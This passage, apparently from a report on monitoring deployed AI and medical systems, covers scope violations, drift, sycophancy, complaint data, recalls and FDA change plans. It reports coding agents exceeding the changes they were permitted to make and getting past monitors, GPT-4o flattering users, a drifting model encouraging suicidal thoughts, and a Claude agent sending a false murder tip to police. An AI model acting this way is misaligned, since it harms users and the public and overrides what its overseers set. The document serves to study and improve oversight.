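An AI agent can also leave its scope through its actions, for example by changing a file that the user did not ask it to touch. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three coding agents each carried out 128 tasks, and out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. When the researchers repeated the tasks with a clear statement of what each agent was allowed to change, none made such a change. The permission checks wrongly blocked actions at rates of about 6, 1 and 0 percent.

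By the rule of 3/*n*, zero violations in 128 tasks is still consistent with a violation rate of up to 2.3 percent for each agent. The repeated runs also cannot show how many violations the permission check would miss, because no violations occurred.

Agents may overstep a clearly stated boundary when it stands in the way of their goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks with explicit boundaries and put them under pressure to succeed. Depending on the model, the agents overstepped the boundaries in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. Automatic rules alone found violations in only 4 to 32 percent of runs, and an AI grader that read the full record of each run found the rest. Developers who rely on simple rules to monitor agents could miss many violations.

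### Gradual departure in long conversations

A conversation can start within the validated conditions and move outside them even if no single request looks out of place. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models can depart noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the model gives less attention to the original instructions as the conversation grows.

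*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) tested models on a growing list of constraints. Over ten turns, accuracy fell from 72 to 6 percent for a small model and from 93 to 40 percent for a larger one. Part of this decline comes from the growing number of constraints. If each turn adds one and the larger model has an independent 93 percent chance of satisfying each, it satisfies all ten only 48 percent of the time. An assistant that passed a test on single requests could therefore fail most long conversations without getting worse at any one step.

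Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of conversation length by keeping question difficulty constant. Three models tracked records such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When the models received an exact summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, their accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher.

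During the decline, the models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent as before, and repeated answers became more alike in wording even as more of them were wrong. Neither these usual warning signs nor standard drift detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. Şenol tested small, older models, so newer ones may last longer before they fail. But a monitor that checks for hesitation or contradiction will miss any model that is consistently wrong.

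A model's internal activity may be a better signal of changes in its behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models in their normal role as assistants and while they played hundreds of characters, from consultants to ghosts. The difference between the average activity in the assistant role and the average across the characters gives a direction, and the position of a model's activity along that direction shows how close the model is to its normal role. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to that role, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved them away from it.

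In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such responses by keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range, without making the models less capable. A hospital that uses a model through a supplier's online service usually cannot access this activity, so the supplier would have to monitor it.

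The hospital can still include conversation length in the envelope. If it has validated an assistant for taking patients' histories in up to 15 turns, software can count the turns exactly and pass the patient to a nurse at the sixteenth. The nurse will need a summary of the conversation. In Şenol's experiment, a separate program calculated the exact state, but a summary written by the assistant could repeat mistakes the assistant made earlier. The nurse should therefore confirm the main facts with the patient.

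## User feedback, complaints and incident reports

Drift tests and runtime monitors check for the kinds of problems engineers anticipated. Users can notice problems nobody anticipated, such as a discharge letter that is accurate but frightens the patient. Their feedback also costs the developer very little.

Most failures never reach the developer, because a user has to notice the failure, connect it with the AI system, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. If each of these steps happens half the time, the developer hears about one failure in 16. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists similar obstacles in hospitals: staff don't recognise that a device contributed to the harm, don't know how to report it, or work where people generally don't report such things. Users are more likely to report obvious and annoying failures than subtle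 ones, so the reports are also a biased sample.

### Ratings

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Ratings come only from users who choose to click, and many never do. A rating records what the user thought just after reading the reply, usually before acting on it. A patient who gets a clear, friendly but wrong explanation of a dose may well click thumbs-up.

Ratings can improve while the service gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their business plans, and 300 of the plans have a serious flaw. An honest chatbot that points out the flaws gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent of the people with sound plans and 40 percent of the others, which makes 630 + 120 = 750. A chatbot that praises every plan gets a thumbs-up from 90 percent of everyone, or 900 people. Its approval is 15 percentage points higher, but 300 people have received worse advice.

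### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The other signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.

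Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal, together with changes to memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

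The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, although they also covered questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it.

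That last result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks in the test. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this measure whether or not it helped them.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between a few subjective comments and good quantitative results. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

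The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people were exposed to the model within a few days.

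Users approved of the model in the A/B test but complained about it within days of release. One possible reason is scale. If one user in 1,000 has an alarming conversation, a test on 5,000 people includes about five such users, and their ratings barely change the average. A release to millions includes thousands of them, and some post their conversations online, where people who were not being flattered can judge them. Time probably mattered too, since praise that is pleasant at first can become grating after a few days. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

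OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and consider a trial phase for volunteers. Volunteers could describe problems in more detail than a thumbs-down allows, but people who sign up to test software probably differ from those who turn to a chatbot in distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not focused enough on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had become much more common within a year.

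The sycophancy tests seem the most useful of these changes because they measure something other than approval. A tester can present the same flawed plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model's assessment changes. A user's approval in the moment is only a rough guide to whether the product serves that user's needs. To find out whether its discharge letters work, a hospital could phone some patients two weeks later and ask which medicines they are taking. Their answers would be much more informative than ratings of the letter.

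### Corrections and overrides

When a doctor edits a drafted letter or dismisses an alert, the software can record it without extra work for the doctor. These records cover every case the doctor handles, so they avoid the bias that arises when only some people choose to give feedback. Doctors also know the right answer more often than the public does.

Overrides are hard to interpret. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. An overridden alert may be wrong, correct but useless because the doctor already knew about the interaction and had accepted it, or correct and important but shown to someone in a hurry. Asking for a reason helps a little, though a busy doctor may pick the first one in the list. Edits to letters are just as hard to interpret, since many only change the style.

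Users also accept wrong output. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes automation bias, in which clinicians accept a machine's advice without questioning or checking it. This bias makes the correction rate a misleading measure of quality over time, because it can fall even as the error rate rises. Suppose that in the first month 10 percent of an assistant's draft letters contain an error and doctors catch 80 percent of these, so they correct 8 percent of the drafts. A year later, a new model version has raised the error rate to 12 percent, but the doctors have come to trust the assistant and catch only half of the errors, so they correct 6 percent of the drafts.

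The share of letters that go out with an error has tripled, from 2 to 6 percent, but the hospital's dashboard shows a 25 percent improvement. To tell a real improvement from a rise in errors, the hospital has to keep giving some letters to a second doctor after the staged release has ended.

### Complaints and three faults at Anthropic

Complaints take more effort than ratings, so users submit fewer of them, but they often describe what went wrong. In August and early September 2025, complaints revealed faults in Anthropic's Claude models that the company's own tests had missed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the episode in unusual detail.

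The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

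The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally made the models choose very unlikely words or characters, so a person who asked a question in English might find Thai script in the answer. The third came from a software change that exposed a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the options.

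Users had begun complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual level of discontent. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Some arithmetic shows why a small fault is so hard to find this way. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2 percent of the replies they rate, and to 10 percent of those from the wrong servers. The fault then raises the overall share as follows:

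| Requests affected | Overall thumbs-down rate | Ratings needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2.06% | about 380,000 |
| 16% | 3.28% | about 1,100 |

The last column gives the number of ratings needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise with an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level, assuming the normal rate is exactly 2 percent every day. In practice, the rate varies by more than 0.06 percentage points for other reasons, so no number of ratings would make the smaller fault distinguishable from this variation.

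The developer can detect the fault with far fewer ratings by recording which server produced each rated reply. A rise from 2 to 10 percent is detectable after about 43 ratings from the faulty servers. If these servers handle 0.8 percent of requests, that takes about 5,400 ratings in total, compared with 380,000 when the server is not recorded. Comparing many groups of servers requires a stricter threshold and therefore more ratings, but the increase is much smaller than the saving. Anthropic says that it had no clear way to connect the complaints with its recent changes, and that it did not immediately link the jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

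The pattern of complaints was confusing as well. A user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for later requests, so some users had serious, repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score on a task hardly changes even though a person watching it work would see the mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

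Users were good judges here because the faults were visible. A programmer knows when code fails to run, and anyone can see Thai characters in an English sentence. With GPT-4o, by contrast, users found the fault pleasant. A developer should therefore take complaints about broken output very seriously, but should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that advice is sound.

### Formal reports of harm

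In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

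The survey of 691 cleared AI devices found 489 adverse events in this database: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These events involved only 36 of the devices.

Even these reports do not all concern AI, because a device on the list of AI products can still fail from a flat battery or a loose bracket. In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 of them (25 percent) might be related to the AI. Another 148 (34 percent) contained too little information to tell. If the same shares applied to the 489 events, between about 120 and 290 of them would be related to AI.

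A large number of reports is also weak evidence of danger. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many of these were user errors, such as one person using expired test strips. The paper treats such reports as a weakness of the data, which is fair when checking whether the device works as specified, but they matter more for validation. If many people use expired strips, the manufacturer could reasonably make the device reject them. Ren and colleagues found that problems in how people used AI devices were the most common trigger for recalls.

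The reports do provide some information. Manufacturers had recalled 39 percent of the devices with adverse events (14 of 36), compared with 4 percent of the devices without any. But part of this difference is probably due to how widely each device is used.

A device with no reports could be safe, rarely used or poorly observed. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often people report the side effects of drugs, and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. By the rule of three, zero reports are consistent with an expected number of up to 3. If hospitals report 6 percent of the injuries from an AI device, up to about 50 injuries (3 ÷ 0.06) could therefore occur without a single report. Nobody knows the reporting rate for AI devices, but there are good reasons to think it is lower than for drugs.

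One of these reasons is that many AI errors are invisible to the people they harm. When the X-ray tool fails to flag an urgent scan, no alert appears. The scan waits in the ordinary queue until a radiologist finds the problem and treats the case as bad luck. The patient may not know that software had a part in it. The tool is also expected to miss one urgent scan in ten, so a single miss is arguably not a malfunction. Even if the number of misses doubles, no individual patient's record shows the change. Only an independent study revealed how many patients Epic's first sepsis model missed.

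Hospitals also cannot easily learn from each other's reports. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of shared information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. It draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, collected for the US standards institute, NIST. It leaves open how to limit the burden on users, which matters because every extra field in a reporting form makes people less likely to finish it.

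### Finding failures that nobody reported

A developer can search its own records for failures, but this can be slow. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an internal test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

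No complaint could have revealed the tip sooner, because the only people who could have complained had no reason to suspect an AI model. Most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came from a review of transcripts that began in July. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the review looked first for serious incidents in cybersecurity tests and later for milder ones. Looking for serious incidents first makes sense, but it lets a mild failure go undetected for months. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such incidents happen.

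A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search in which an AI agent picked out roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. A scan of these found three incidents, but the agent had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, based on signs such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no other case as serious. This conclusion depends on how well the first stage worked, and reviewing a random sample of the other 98 percent would help to show how much it missed.

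Conversations with real users raise a further difficulty, because people tell chatbots things they would not want an engineer to read. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that finds patterns in conversations without showing them to its analysts. It works in several steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
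2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without identifying details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Analysts see the descriptions, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, and the size of each group.

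On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94 percent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, and only their similarity was suspicious. For validation, the most valuable output is a list of what people use the system for, which the developer can compare with the uses it has tested. If 3 percent of conversations with a hospital's appointment assistant are about drug doses, the hospital has discovered use outside the validated conditions that no user would have reported.

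Clio is less suited to finding wrong answers. The model that writes the summaries usually has no ground truth to check answers against, so it may summarize a conversation in which the AI gave a wrong dose as "explaining how to take a medicine". The privacy rules also remove details that a doctor would need to check the answer. Discarding small groups hides rare failures. If the minimum is 100 people, for example, a fault that harmed 40 would not appear.

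Later work on Claude conversations used the same approach to look for specific kinds of harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a false belief about being persecuted. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A model classified the conversations, and it assessed only the potential for harm, not what happened to users afterwards. Still, the higher ratings suggest that the problem with ratings in the GPT-4o episode was not limited to one update.

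### Turning complaints into an error rate

Complaints can support an estimate of the error rate if the developer also checks a random sample of outputs. Suppose a hospital sends out 13,000 AI-drafted discharge letters in three months, and patients and family doctors make justified complaints about 26 of them. Counting only these letters gives an error rate of 0.2 percent. The hospital then has doctors compare 400 randomly chosen letters with the full patient records, and they find errors in 12, or 3 percent. At that rate, an estimated 390 of the 13,000 letters are faulty, with a 95 percent range from roughly 200 to 670, and about one faulty letter in 15 led to a complaint.

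The sample also shows which errors people fail to report:

| Error | Complaints | Found in 400 random letters | Estimated total | Share that led to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment date | 24 | 4 | 130 | 18% |
| Missing medicine | 2 | 8 | 260 | 0.8% |

A patient who arrives at the clinic on the wrong day notices the error immediately, but one whose letter omits a medicine may stop taking it without noticing the error. A hospital that relied on complaints would therefore spend its time fixing dates. The sample contains only 12 errors, so the totals are rough, but the contrast is too large to be chance. Wrong dates account for 92 percent of the complaints but, even at the upper end of the 95 percent range, only about 65 percent of the errors in the letters.

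Checking one sample and then multiplying every later complaint by 15 works only while people complain at the same rate. If complaints double in the next quarter, the letters may have got worse, or the hospital may have started printing a telephone number at the bottom. A new random sample can help distinguish these explanations. Checking 400 letters at six minutes each takes 40 hours a quarter, or about three hours a week.

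A chatbot developer can invite feedback after a random 1 percent of conversations instead of waiting for people to click. The developer then knows how many people it asked and how many ignored the request. This reduces the bias from who chooses to rate, but the ratings still measure approval, so someone also has to check some of the chatbot's replies directly, with the users' permission.

Random samples usually miss very rare errors. If one letter in 10,000 contains another patient's test results, a sample of 400 has only a 4 percent chance of including one. The full set of 13,000 letters contains one or two on average, and the person who opens one is very likely to complain. The hospital should investigate a complaint like that immediately, even if it is the only one.

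## From a warning to a decision: restricting, correcting and validating again

A complaint or an alarm protects patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. In 2025 the US standards institute, NIST, held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after release. Rao and colleagues, who wrote up the results, quote a participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

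A full response has seven steps. Staff confirm the warning, judge how serious the fault is, restrict the system or go back to an earlier version, find the cause, correct it, validate the correction, and widen use again. The order can change. If a fault could kill someone, staff should restrict the system before confirming the warning.

### Confirming a warning and choosing a response

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool rereads 20 random scans a day and confirms about one positive case among them. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 3 then takes about 46 days to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, and gives a false alarm about every 14 months.

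After an alarm, the hospital can check its archived scans. The 2,000 scans from the last ten days include about 100 that show the finding, and rereading all 2,000 takes about 100 hours. The hospital could treat 15 or more misses per 100 positive scans as a real decline in sensitivity. If sensitivity is still 0.90, chance produces that many misses about 7 percent of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.80, the check fails to detect the decline about 8 percent of the time.

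How serious the decline is depends on what would happen without the tool. Suppose scans wait an average of 60 minutes in the ordinary queue, and flagged scans wait only 10. Reading the 28 flagged scans first each day raises the average wait for an unflagged scan to about 68 minutes. Urgent scans then wait 16 minutes on average at a sensitivity of 0.90 and 22 minutes at 0.80, compared with 60 if the hospital switched the tool off. In this example, the worse tool is still much better than none, as long as the radiologists read the unflagged scans properly. If they have started to only glance at those scans, nobody may ever see a finding that the tool misses, and the hospital has a good reason to stop using it.

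The hospital usually has options between carrying on and switching the tool off. If the misses come from one scanner, it can stop using the tool on that scanner. It can also set a maximum wait for unflagged scans. If the decline began with an update, the quickest remedy is to restore the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Restoring the old version doesn't help if the decline began with a new scanner, because nobody validated the old version on that scanner either.

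### Writing the plan before the alarm

A hospital that waits for an alarm before deciding what counts as serious will decide under pressure from a manufacturer that does not want to lose a customer and radiologists who do not want a longer queue. Rao and colleagues found the same tension in industry, where competitive pressure works against oversight. If the hospital sets its thresholds before it has any results, nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome. A written rule also lets a junior doctor act at night without first having to persuade anyone.

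A short plan for the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Condition for normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, view or scanner outside the envelope | The tool withholds its result, and the scan stays in the ordinary queue marked "not assessed" | None, since only that scan is affected |
| New scanner, new software version or new definition of the finding | Staff hide the flags on affected scans and run the tool in shadow mode | At most 14 misses per 100 positives |
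| CUSUM score reaches 3 | Radiologists reread the last 2,000 scans within five working days; until then, no unflagged scan waits more than 90 minutes | At most 14 misses per 100 positives |
| 15 or more misses per 100 positives | The head of radiology restores the previous version if an update caused the decline, and otherwise stops using the tool on the affected scanners | Engineers have found the cause, and the corrected tool passes on new scans |
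| A miss may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The head of radiology reviews the case the same day, suspends the tool if the fault could recur, and reports the case | The head of radiology and the patient safety officer agree in writing |

The head of radiology can stop the tool without anyone else's agreement, but after a serious injury two people have to agree before it returns. This makes an unnecessary stop more likely than an unsafe restart, which is right when the hospital can fall back on the ordinary queue. The second row takes the longest. A scanner that produces a tenth of the images yields about one positive a day, so collecting 100 positives takes more than three months. The hospital could shorten this by borrowing scans from another hospital with the same scanner model.

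The plan calls for new scans after a correction because a developer can easily make a tool pass on the cases that exposed the fault. Passing those cases doesn't show that the correction works on similar ones or that it left the tool's other behaviour unchanged.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. The company set out the history in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

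Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and a car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it, which turned out to be the first known case.

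In October engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common, and found the cause. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. After validation that Waymo called successful, the company installed the correction on all 3,067 cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a formal recall. By then its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour, though there had been no collisions.

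Much of this was good practice. Monitoring found a rare fault within about a week of the wide release, engineers traced it to one change, and the company rolled out the correction gradually. But the filing mentions no limit on driving near schools during the eight weeks between the first event and the end of the rollout. The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That restriction would have covered only a few hours a day.

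The correction does not seem to have been enough. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, although the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining other incidents from January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

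These reports show that violations continued, but the rate is unknown because nobody has published how many school buses the cars encountered. The later incidents could also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish. The lack of citations since March is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, so some violations may have gone uncited.

Part of the trouble was the word "complete", which meant that Waymo had finished installing the new software, not that it had shown the software worked. Suppose the old software wrongly drove on in 1 of 500 encounters. By the rule of 3/*n*, it would take 1,500 encounters without a violation to show that the new rate was lower, and 15,000 to show that it was less than a tenth of the old one. If each of 3,000 cars met a stopped school bus every ten school days, the fleet would need 5 school days for the first result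 and 50 for the second. A recall could stay open until the manufacturer had that evidence.

### Closed freeway lanes

The same pattern appeared on freeways in 2026, and a regulator intervened the second time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first round. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Their software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

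On 8 June the company decided to recall 3,871 cars. From 16 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and slowed the cars near them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June.

In the autumn, cars again entered closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

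California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and a pattern that earlier corrections had not ended. After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides, including those in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California has no authority, but it continued city rides.

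On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which by Rivers's account cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. It still had no permanent fix on 30 November, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

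Restriction is clearly the right response here. A car kept off freeways cannot hit a road worker there, whatever is wrong with its software, and passengers lose only some time. Waymo can also impose the limit on every car at once because it owns them all. According to NHTSA, the company also tightened its weather limits while it worked on software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. In the terms used for the X-ray tool, Waymo shrank its envelope until it had evidence for the larger one.

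The timing is harder to defend. In May the company acted within a day, after seven cars had entered closed lanes on the same date. In the autumn the incidents spanned more than five weeks, and the nationwide pause came only after California had acted. Suppose Waymo had announced in June that it would suspend freeway rides after three more entries into closed lanes, until it had found the cause. That rule would have stopped the rides by 5 November, before the highway patrol incident and the three on 9 November. People need a fixed trigger when incidents accumulate slowly, because no single one looks bad enough to justify a costly decision.

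Waymo also probably couldn't have validated the June correction in the nine days between its first installation and the return to freeways. Engineers can replay the spring incidents and build simulated closures in that time, and they may have begun testing earlier, but road crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in more ways than those tests are likely to cover. A gradual return, for example starting only on roads with no planned work, would have given Waymo more evidence at less risk to workers.

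Before it reopens freeways to Waymo's driverless cars, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timeline, and "reliably" does not specify how many closures the cars must handle without a mistake. Handling 300 closures without a mistake would only rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to gather this evidence because they can intervene.

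### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

A driverless car company can install a correction within days, but a medical device maker may first need the FDA's permission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The review can take months, which discourages useful updates as well as careless ones. In 2022 Congress therefore let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), under which a manufacturer can make specified changes without a new submission.

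FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes, such as retraining the X-ray tool on images from two more makes of scanner. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, such as a sensitivity of at least 0.88 on every make of scanner. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks.

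If the retrained tool passes, the manufacturer documents the result and releases the tool. If it fails, the plan does not permit the release. The FDA has in effect agreed to the test before anyone knows the result, so a PCCP has the same advantage as the hospital's own response plan.

A PCCP covers only the changes it describes, and these generally have to stay within the device's intended use, so a version that reads children's scans or looks for a second disease needs a new submission. It can't include a repair for a fault nobody has foreseen, such as the error in Waymo's cars that appeared only when a new prediction method interacted with an old feature. It also authorises changes to the manufacturer's product, not to how a hospital uses it, so a more sensitive version that produces twice as many flags might pass every test in the protocol and still overwhelm a small radiology department.

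The acceptance criteria need particular care when a plan allows many updates. If each version may be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 0.90 to 0.80 after five updates even though every version passed. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing each version with the one the FDA originally authorised.

### Testing a changed device against its original benchmarks

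The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices describes a similar approach, in which the manufacturer would retest a changed device on the benchmarks it passed before authorisation. Retesting is quick and exposes no patients to the changed device. Comparing every version with the same baseline also prevents a gradual decline in performance.

A benchmark score can hide important changes. Suppose the authorised version answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 910, having corrected 40 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. With 70 answers that changed between right and wrong, chance alone could shift the total by about 16 either way, so the gain of 10 is no evidence of improvement. The 30 new mistakes matter more. If a few of them are answers advising people with chest pain to stay at home, the manufacturer should not release the version, whatever its score. Reviewers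 should therefore look at the individual answers that got worse.

Repeated use also makes a benchmark less reliable. A manufacturer that tests twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest score has partly selected for luck, and the questions may end up in a later model's training data. Keeping some questions secret helps with both problems. An answer that was right at authorisation can also become wrong when a medical guideline changes. The manufacturer then has to correct the benchmark and retest the old version of the system on it, so that its score can be compared with the new version's.

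Even a perfect benchmark tests only part of what the FDA looked at before authorisation. If a new version asks longer questions, more patients may give up halfway through, and a benchmark with fixed questions won't reveal this. A change like this also calls for repeating some of the clinical confirmation, for example with actors playing patients.

### When the supplier changes the model

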